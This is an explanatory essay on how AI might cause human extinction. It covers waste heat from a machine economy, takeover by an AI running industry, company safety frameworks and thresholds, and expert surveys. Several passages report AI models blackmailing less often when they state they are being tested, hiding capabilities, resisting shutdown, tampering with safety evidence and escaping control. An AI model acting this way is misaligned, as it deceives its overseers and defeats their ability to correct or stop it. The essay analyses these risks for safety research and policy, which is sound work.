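To keep a steady temperature, the Earth has to radiate as much energy as it takes in. The energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If machines add *Q* terawatts of heat from a source other than sunlight, such as nuclear reactors, the new average surface temperature is roughly

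*T* = 288 × (1 + *Q* / 122,000)^(1/4)

in kelvin, where 288 K is today's average of about 15 °C. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use an equivalent formula. An extra 1% of the absorbed sunlight gives 288 × 1.01^(1/4), which is about 288.7 K, or 0.7 °C of warming. An amount equal to all the absorbed sunlight gives 288 × 2^(1/4), or about 342 K.

| Extra heat | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today | Average temperature |
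|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 1 | 0 | 15 °C, with about 0.01 °C of warming |
| 1,220 TW | 61 | About 6 | 15.7 °C |
| 22,000 TW | 1,100 | About 10 | 27 °C |
| 122,000 TW | 6,100 | 12 to 13 | 69 °C |

*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) also finds that about 22,000 TW would warm the surface by 12 °C. If energy use grew by 2% a year, the world would reach that level around 2370. Reaching 122,000 TW would take about 440 years at 2% growth, or 880 years at 1%, but a robot economy that doubled its energy use every year would get there in less than 13 years. The danger depends much more on how fast machines could expand than on today's energy use.

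The formula is very simple and leaves out several things that matter:

- **Water vapour, clouds and ice.** Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with detailed climate simulations of two industrial regions. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so it was somewhat too low. For the largest amount of heat in the table it could be far too low, and the oceans might evaporate.
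- **Differences between places.** The formula gives only a global average. If every place warmed by 54 °C, the South Pole, which averages about −49 °C now, would average about 5 °C. So 69 °C on its own doesn't prove that nobody could survive anywhere, although water vapour would probably make the real outcome much worse.
- **Time.** The oceans absorb a lot of heat, so the surface would take years or decades to reach its new temperature.
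- **Solar power.** Panels on the ground use sunlight that mostly would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat mainly by absorbing light that would otherwise have reflected into space. Even if perfectly black panels covered the whole planet and reflected nothing, the same formula gives an average temperature of about 42 °C, which is 27 °C warmer than today. Power that satellites collected and beamed down to the surface, however, would count as extra heat.

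*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) puts the limit on growth in energy use at the point where the resulting heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C, and argues that greater efficiency can't remove this limit. The heat would endanger people's lives long before that. The paper is right that all energy used on Earth becomes heat, but energy use doesn't have to keep growing, and an AI could use solar power or move its factories into space.

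Some people doubt that machines could ever use the planet on this scale. *Why They Disagree* includes the arguments that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI, and that a system which destroyed its surroundings would destroy itself. The claim about energy is hard to reconcile with the 122,000 TW of sunlight, about 6,000 times what humanity uses. The argument about self-destruction is stronger, because machines also need cooling and would have a reason to stop before the heat damaged them. But they could tolerate more heat than people can, so people might die at a temperature where the machines still benefited from building more.

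### An AI that already controls industry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied to the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that the study considers only known tools and asks whether each could kill everyone directly. A superintelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods people have already thought of, and it wouldn't have to begin by killing everyone.

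The reply cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The attack killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands then surrendered. An AI might similarly take control by killing relatively few people, or none if it relied on persuasion. It could then kill the rest by any method, over any length of time.

Some LessWrong readers were not convinced by the reply. One said that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods that could cause extinction, and that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools. Another wanted a concrete example. A defender answered that historical genocides show how easily a ruler can kill a population once it is under control, even with simple technology.

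Both historical comparisons have the same weakness. The German army occupied the Netherlands with soldiers, and genocides have relied on large numbers of human killers. An AI would have to recruit such people or replace them with machines. If it recruited them, it would eventually have to kill them too, and they might realize this in advance.

Still, the critics are right that control would change the problem. An AI that people could no longer stop would not need to hide its actions, which is one of the four requirements in the RAND study. It might not need another, the objective of causing extinction. The study says that extinction would not be plausible in any of its three cases unless somebody intended it, which makes sense while people can intervene. If a company's gases began to overheat the planet, governments would try to shut its factories. But if an AI ran the factories and governments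 had no power over it, the AI could go on heating the planet simply because it didn't care. ÓhÉigeartaigh also gives large-scale changes to the Earth's environment as an example of how an AI indifferent to human survival might cause extinction.

Control would also weaken the safeguards Vermeer recommends: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on greenhouse gases, and better pandemic surveillance. These would be worth having even if AI never became dangerous, but somebody has to enforce the restrictions on gases.

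The other two requirements are control of the physical systems that do the damage and the ability to keep running without people. The critics assume the AI has the first and say little about the second. They argue that it would have billions of years to carry out its plans, but without robots that could repair and replace everything it depended on, it would have only as long as its human workers kept going. The critics therefore also need to show that the AI would have unlimited time. No existing AI controls industry or has machines that could maintain it without people, and anyone arguing that a future AI could kill everyone has to explain how it would get both.

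## Why do safety tests concentrate on cyber and biological weapons?

Leading AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities, although no model yet controls industry or could keep itself running without people. Each company publishes a framework that lists the dangers it looks for. The framework also sets a threshold for most of these dangers, which is the level of ability at which the company plans to strengthen its safeguards.

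OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, two of which concern weapons or attacks. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds, none of which is about cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, puts weapons and manipulation under misuse and covers automated AI research and misalignment in a separate part. The European Union has a code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, its main law on AI. Those that do must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

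| Document | Weapons and attacks | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber | AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological, at two levels | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber | Harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
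| EU code, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber | Harmful manipulation; loss of control |

These choices matter outside the companies because lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on company frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Laws have also influenced companies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the new legal requirements. It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in OpenAI's older framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the older framework, much of which dates from 2023.

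### Why weapons suit a threshold

OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that AI adds something to the danger that was not there before. A danger is instantaneous if the harm happens too fast for anyone to respond, and irremediable if nobody can undo the harm.

An engineered disease meets all five criteria. Someone could misuse a model that exists today, so the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. Specialists know which skills most attackers lack, and testers can check whether a model supplies them. Cyber skills are even easier to measure, because testers can set up a practice network and see whether the model breaks in. The threat from an AI whose goals conflict with human survival would also be severe, and many researchers find it plausible, but nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't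 exist.

The companies' thresholds are far below extinction. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Eight thousand deaths would be about one person in a million worldwide. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, which killed well under 1% of the world's population. A company has good reason to prevent disasters on this scale whether or not they could end humanity.

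Anthropic's two biological thresholds differ mainly in whom the AI helps. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, and there may be only hundreds of those. Both thresholds concern how many more people could cause a catastrophe, not whether that catastrophe could reach everyone.

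A threshold also achieves little unless the company acts on it. GovAI explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

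### What the tests find

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Of the 153 participants, 77 had access to AI models from mid-2025 and 76 worked without them. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the full set of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

The AI therefore gave no detectable advantage, but with only nine successes the trial couldn't rule out a large one. A standard calculation puts the novices' success rate with AI at about 0.2 to 2.8 times the rate without it, at 95% confidence. The trial also didn't test the more capable models released in 2026.

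Cyber tests have produced a clearer result. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its new model Astra had reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the classification, the first at that level, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

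Neither result measures the risk of extinction. Even if AI had tripled the novices' success rate, the trial would have shown only that AI improves laboratory skills. It would not have shown that a disease could reach people who had isolated themselves, which was the main obstacle RAND found. The trial also offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because a superintelligent AI wouldn't need to rely on a novice.

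The cyber classification is more relevant to extinction. A cyberattack probably couldn't kill everyone by itself, but an AI that can break into well-protected systems has one of the abilities it would need to escape control, copy itself or take over other people's machines. Astra's classification is therefore evidence about one way an AI could gain power, even though OpenAI created the category largely with human attackers in mind. It is not evidence that Astra would seek power or could keep itself running without people.

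### Ability and inclination

A capability test measures what a model can do when asked. Whether it would do the same thing unasked is a separate question about its inclinations, which researchers often call propensities.

Suppose two models can each break into a practice network in 80% of attempts. One attacks only when a user asks, while the other launches an unprompted attack in one of every 1,000 tasks. Both get the same score on a test of hacking ability. But with a million tasks a day, the second model would launch about 1,000 unprompted attacks a day, and about 800 would succeed.

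Testers can look for unprompted attacks directly, but finding rare behaviour takes many tests. If a model attacks in one task out of 1,000, the chance that 3,000 tests all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. To be equally confident of catching a model that attacks in one task out of 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests. These estimates hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far less often in runs where it stated that it was being tested.

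Even when a test catches unprompted attacks, its results can reflect both ability and inclination. Suppose a new model completes an attack that nobody requested in 20% of simulated runs, and an older model does so in 5%. The new model may be more willing to attack, better at finishing the attacks it begins, or both. Comparing how often each model tried would help separate these explanations. If both tried in 25% of runs, they were equally willing, and the new model was better at completing attacks.

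Low scores can also mislead if a model deliberately hides what it can do. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added research categories that year for whether a model can conceal its capabilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent its own shutdown. These categories still cover only abilities, and a model that could prevent its own shutdown might never try to.

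Testing ability first makes sense because if a model cannot sabotage anything important, nobody needs to know whether it is inclined to. Anthropic accepts that an argument for safety may rest mainly on limited ability while the danger is only just plausible, and expects to need evidence about inclinations later. The argument from limited ability weakens as models improve, and it probably no longer holds for hacking.

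### Misalignment in the frameworks

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI most closely matches scenarios in which an AI takes control. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive systems, if its sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might influence its successor's training or tamper with evidence about its own safety.

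Because no single score can show whether a model is safe in this sense, Anthropic asks developers to make a strong argument that it is. The argument might combine restrictions on what the model can access, monitoring of what it does, tests of whether it could commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument of this kind. It mainly claims that the company's models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. The report acknowledges that models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow, and that they might recognise tests more often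 than anyone realises. Any of these would undermine the evidence for the claims, so the argument is much less secure than a direct measurement of hacking skill.

The threshold for automated research is more numerical, though it has proved hard to apply. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. The threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, which Hubinger fears could lead to superintelligence.

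In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgement than the company would like. An outside assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

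On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had published its judgement that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But thresholds are attractive because they draw a clear line, and that line is lost when a company has to rely on forecasts to decide whether it has met one.

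New precautions followed within weeks of the announcement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future ones. A threshold can therefore be useful even when the evidence is uncertain, if it makes a company act before the danger arrives.

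### Manipulation and slow loss of influence

The companies disagree about whether their safety frameworks should cover manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, along with the risk of models resisting shutdown. Google is concerned about models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and it tests for this partly with human participants. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, choosing to address it in other ways, such as rules about political campaigning. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation.

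Researchers could use tests of manipulation to study takeover as well as misuse. An AI that can change an official's mind for a customer could probably do so for its own ends. But most of these tests involve short contact with strangers, while an AI adviser seeking power might spend years earning the trust of a few people.

None of the four documents has a threshold for gradual disempowerment. This danger fits OpenAI's criteria poorly because it is slow, hard to measure and reversible for a long time. It also isn't a property of any one model. A company could test a model thoroughly, find that it does exactly what users want, and sell it to thousands of employers who then replace their staff.

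The EU code could partly cover the problem, since companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. But its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to the providers of the most advanced models, who can assess what their own models do but cannot easily see how much influence people are losing across a whole economy, let alone restore it.

### Are developers measuring the wrong danger?

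The best argument for concentrating on weapons is that they could kill many people soon. A terrorist with a capable model would be enough to cause those deaths, so the argument doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible or what goals it would have. The tests also help against misaligned AI to some extent. Protecting a model from thieves makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere, and securing hospitals and power grids makes them harder for any attacker to seize.

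Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's policy doesn't reflect the risks of powerful AI as he understands them, especially the risks of automated research. More generally, a company that tests what is easy to measure may become very good at passing its own tests while the larger danger grows. This resembles Christiano's worry about institutions that get better at looking successful. Getting a model to refuse every request for help with a weapon is a real achievement, but it is almost no evidence about what a much more capable successor would do once nobody could switch it off.

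Critics have not yet offered a reliable alternative. A threshold for "goals that conflict with human survival" would be useless if nobody could tell when a model had crossed it, and a bad measurement could create false confidence. This is a reason to put more work into measuring inclinations, not to leave them out. Testing for weapons is justified because those risks are near, but that doesn't justify neglecting most other tests.

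The balance has started to shift towards testing what models are inclined to do, partly because cyber tests can no longer do what OpenAI designed them for. Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so the scale cannot distinguish Astra from a successor that is far better at hacking. How the successor is inclined to use that ability then matters more. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment tests and close monitoring for models in use inside the company, before any public release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that month and called for mandatory testing by governments or independent organisations, and for risk assessments that also cover internal models, which are the best placed to sabotage the research meant to keep their successors safe.

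## How do researchers compare the pathways, and which do they think likely?

Company tests cover only some of the ways AI could end humanity. Researchers have also tried to compare the dangers that nobody can test yet, but their schemes classify the same events differently. The *AI 2027* ending in which everyone dies is useful for comparing these schemes. In it, an AI called Consensus-1 runs a booming robot economy, releases a disease and sends drones after the survivors.

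### One blow or many small ones

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks and job losses weaken society over time, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

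Suppose a society can survive any shock up to size 10, and AI does enough damage each year to lower that limit by 1. After seven years, a shock of size 4 would destroy the society, although it would have survived the same shock at the start. Anyone who studied only the final shock would miss most of the cause, which is the seven years of earlier damage.

*AI 2027* has a decisive ending, in which one superintelligent AI kills most people within hours. The AI can do this only because governments and companies have spent years giving AI more power, so "decisive" describes the ending better than the events that lead to it.

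Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe also differs from gradual disempowerment, which needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. People could lose their influence while the economy kept growing. The trigger for an accumulative catastrophe might be a war or an epidemic unrelated to AI. It might also be a biological weapon, so knowing that a scenario involves one doesn't tell us which type of catastrophe it is.

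Many people treat extinction and AI's social harms as separate subjects. Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. He did not consider hers "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, work on misinformation or surveillance could also reduce existential risk. Her argument is more convincing about collapse than about extinction, though, since a collapse would probably leave survivors.

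The philosopher Vredenburgh also uses this distinction, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of AI risk would have to be more complicated to cover more of the ways AI could threaten humanity.

### Seven dimensions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six risks along seven dimensions. Three of the risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, which Chin chose because AI companies already test for them. The others are gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between countries. *AI 2027* fits best under sudden loss of control, which Chin illustrates with a similar fictional story about an AI that makes biological weapons and builds drones.

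| Dimension | Question | Chin's answer for sudden loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | It varies |
| Competency | Does the AI cause harm by succeeding or by failing? | By succeeding |
| Entity | Do people or AI systems cause the harm? | AI systems |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause the harm, or do several? | One |
| Linearity | Does each step lead directly to the next, or are there feedback loops? | Directly |
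| Reach | Does the harm fall mainly on those involved, or on outsiders? | On those involved |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a side effect of other changes? | A direct effect |

Most of these answers fit Consensus-1, a single AI that achieves its goals. The answer about reach does not fit, because nearly everyone who dies in *AI 2027* had no part in building the AI. The scheme also separates the takeover from the race between the United States and China, although the race is why the fictional company keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that real risks overlap.

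Chin's diagrams of each pathway are more useful because they show where people could step in. People could act early against a biological weapon by limiting what AI design tools can do, or late by containing the epidemic. For a sudden loss of control, Chin puts nearly all the safeguards early, such as halting development when AI gets close to automating its own research. For a gradual loss of control, most safeguards have to come later, because few people would want to prevent AI from becoming good at useful work. These safeguards include managing how employers use AI and making sure people can still afford what they need.

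A gradual process can also end suddenly. Chin's example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Trading firms had taken years to hand their decisions to fast algorithms, but the algorithms' reactions to one another took minutes.

### What would have to fail

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki take a different approach in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They break a catastrophe into steps and look for the barrier that could stop each one. *AI 2027* fits their main sequence well:

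1. A hazard appears, when the company's AI develops goals of its own.
2. It affects the real world, as the AI advises the government and runs factories.
3. The effects spread across the world's economy and armies.
4. People fail to intervene while they still can.
5. A catastrophe follows, when the disease kills most people.
6. The survivors fail to preserve or rebuild anything, because drones kill them.

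Each step needs its own evidence. An experiment in which a model deceives its testers supports the first step but is not evidence about whether anyone would survive the disease. Without the drones, the story might describe a catastrophe with survivors rather than extinction.

The Sienickis use a shorter sequence for permanent disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone to die. People hand important decisions to AI, lose real influence, and then lose every realistic way of getting it back.

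They also compare what AI can do with people's ability to control it:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> is AI's ability to affect the world at time *t*, *C*<sub>control</sub> is people's ability to monitor, restrict and stop it, and *G* is the gap. Suppose AI's ability rises from 10 to 20 while people's control rises from 15 to 22. The gap goes from −5 to −2, so control is still ahead, but by less. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, however, and the Sienickis call the formula conceptual shorthand. They give no probabilities, so their method can show what an argument leaves out but not how likely a catastrophe is.

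### Four pathways side by side

These schemes help compare four pathways to extinction. In the table, "takeover with a weapon" means an AI gains control and kills people deliberately, while "takeover, then resource use" means people die because the AI's industry leaves them nowhere to live.

| | Misuse of a biological weapon | Takeover with a weapon | Takeover, then resource use | Gradual disempowerment |
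|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Possibly months once a disease spreads | Perhaps years of preparation, then a quick attack | Probably years of industrial growth, though Bostrom imagines days or weeks | Probably decades |
| **Who intends the deaths?** | A person or group | The AI | Nobody | Usually nobody |
| **Warning signs** | Suspicious requests or purchases, then an outbreak | Deception or sabotage, unless the AI hides it | The same, followed by very visible construction | People's falling share of income and decisions |
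| **Room for recovery** | Good if isolated communities survive | Very little once the AI controls industry and weapons | Very little, even if people see what is happening | Good at first, then less each year |
| **Evidence** | Strong that disease can kill millions, weak that it could kill everyone | Early signs of misbehaviour in AI systems, but no takeover | The same, plus sound physics about overheating | Reasonable for lost influence, weak for extinction |
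| **Main safeguards** | Screening, disease surveillance and treatment | Alignment, monitoring, secure computers and limits on access to weapons | Alignment, monitoring and human control of industry | Laws that protect incomes, food supplies and human decisions |

To screen against biological weapons, AI companies block dangerous requests and suppliers check who is buying hazardous materials. This directly reduces the risk of misuse. It could also slow down a misaligned AI that still needed suppliers or human helpers, as Sable does when it releases its disease. Screening would do little against Consensus-1, which already controls most of the world's industry, and would hardly help if people were dying because the planet had overheated or they could no longer afford food.

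Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the four pathways has a 1% chance of causing extinction, for a total of about 4%. If screening removes half of the risk from misuse and a quarter of the risk from a takeover with a weapon, the total falls to 3.25%, or only to 3.5% if a misaligned AI would switch to another weapon. An alignment method that halved the risk from both kinds of takeover would reduce the total from 4% to 3%.

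But if misuse had a 3% chance and each of the other pathways about 0.33%, screening would lower the risk by at least 1.5 percentage points, and the same alignment method would lower it by only about 0.33. A government deciding how much to spend on each safeguard would therefore want to know which pathways are most likely.

### What surveys have asked experts

Few surveys cover pathways. One that did, in August 2020, went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance. It asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had happened. Seventy-five replied, and the results were published in 2021.

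The survey offered five scenarios. One AI might quickly become capable of taking over the world. Many AIs accidentally trained to seek influence might turn on people. AI might pursue goals that are easy to measure until people permanently lost some of their influence. People might fight a war that AI had made possible. People might also deliberately misuse AI outside such a war. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

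The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. Although the medians were similar, respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random.

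Each probability in this survey is a scenario's share of the total chance of an existential catastrophe. Someone who put that total at 20% and gave misuse 10% of it would put the chance of a catastrophe through misuse at 2%. The survey is also old, and its three scenarios about misaligned AI, to which the median researcher gave a combined 50%, include outcomes where people survive. It is therefore weak evidence about which pathway leads to extinction, although it is good evidence that specialists disagreed in 2020.

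AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveys a much broader group of AI researchers. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 respondents. For one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was about 5%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

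Answers to that question are totals that combine two outcomes, disempowerment and extinction. Someone who answers 10% might expect a 9% chance of disempowerment and a 1% chance of extinction, or the reverse. The survey also asked researchers how concerned they were about eleven scenarios, and more than half of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about over half of them. But people can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely, so these ratings don't show which scenarios researchers expect.

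Forecasts about AI can also change quickly. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on how the question was worded. Because forecasts can shift this much, the median of 5% is better read as a sign that many researchers take the danger seriously than as a measurement of the risk.

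Small changes to a question can matter just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event. The organisers adapted AI Impacts' question and asked people to assume that AI development would go largely unimpeded. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that development goes largely unimpeded, a 20% risk if it does, and no risk if it doesn't. They would answer 20% to the Harvard question and 5% to the original.

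Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. People who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it and attend such a summit, so these estimates are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

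In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. That threshold is so far below extinction that the forecasts are almost no evidence about extinction risk.

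| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 researchers in AI safety and governance | Which pathway, if AI has caused an existential catastrophe? | Medians of 10% to 12.5% for five scenarios, 20% for others |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Total chance of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Median of about 5% |
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 people concerned with existential risk | Total chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 25% |
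| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | Chance of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Medians of 62% and 70% |

None of these results is an estimate of extinction alone, and only the 2020 survey includes a question about how likely each pathway is. Citing AI Impacts for a "5% chance of extinction" leaves out the other outcome in its question, which is similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

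### Is biotechnology in human hands the greater danger?

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that people armed with biotechnology are a more urgent threat than superintelligence. He distinguishes an intelligence from the tools it uses to affect the world. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled a security apparatus that killed about a million people in two years. He couldn't have done so in Switzerland, where he would have had no such apparatus. A superintelligence would also have to rely initially on existing tools, and people can misuse those tools before any superintelligence arrives.

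Sotos supports this with a calculation. If *N* people each have an independent probability *P* of ending civilisation in any year, civilisation's median lifetime is

ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

years. With 3,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance each, the median is 231 years. A superintelligence with the same one-in-a-million chance would be just one more dangerous individual, and would shorten the median by only 28 days.

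The result depends on how dangerous the superintelligence is. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which would add as much risk as 50,000 people. Added to the original 3,000 people, it would reduce the median lifetime from 231 years to about 13. If 180,000 people were already able to end civilisation, the same superintelligence would reduce the median only from just under four years to about three, because people would already pose most of the risk.

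Sotos gets 180,000 by counting people who published several papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If that many people had each had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation every year since 2015, it would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Its survival suggests that far fewer people are both able and willing to destroy it, though it doesn't rule out the higher number.

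In his calculation, Sotos also counts the collapse of civilisation as an existential threat, even if many people survive, as they might in the isolated communities RAND described. He therefore makes a better case for preventing engineered epidemics soon than for ranking them above AI takeover as a cause of extinction.

He recommends making dangerous tools harder for anyone to misuse, including a superintelligence, which is useful advice even for people who reject that ranking. But to protect against a takeover followed by resource use, people would have to be as careful with factories and power stations as with laboratories.

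### Where the arguments part ways

For *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the sources of such disagreements in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers. They used several AI models to break each guest's argument into premises. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments, including those of guests who had never met, to find "root" disagreements that did not result from another.

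Researchers found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. If guests were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of the premises | Share of the root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
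| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Most of the remaining premises and disagreements concern definitions. Forecasts make up about a tenth of the premises but a quarter of the disagreements, while current facts make up a much smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. Guests mostly want the same outcome but disagree about what AI will do.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether people can keep AI under control. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. For instance, people's own AI assistants could block another AI's attempts to manipulate them, as a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because software that kept changing itself would have to stay free of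 dangerous errors indefinitely. Four of their seven disagreements would disappear if they agreed on how gradually AI will improve.

The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people may leave out their real reasons in an interview. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding where it conflicts with another. Still, an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months of structured discussion supports the main finding. Those experts hardly changed their minds, and they also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

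This pattern helps explain why the question of which weapon an AI would use seldom settles the argument over extinction. Pessimists most often argue that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people, and optimists most often reply that nobody has a credible way to build a superintelligence soon. Proving that one disease could not reach everyone would not change that disagreement.

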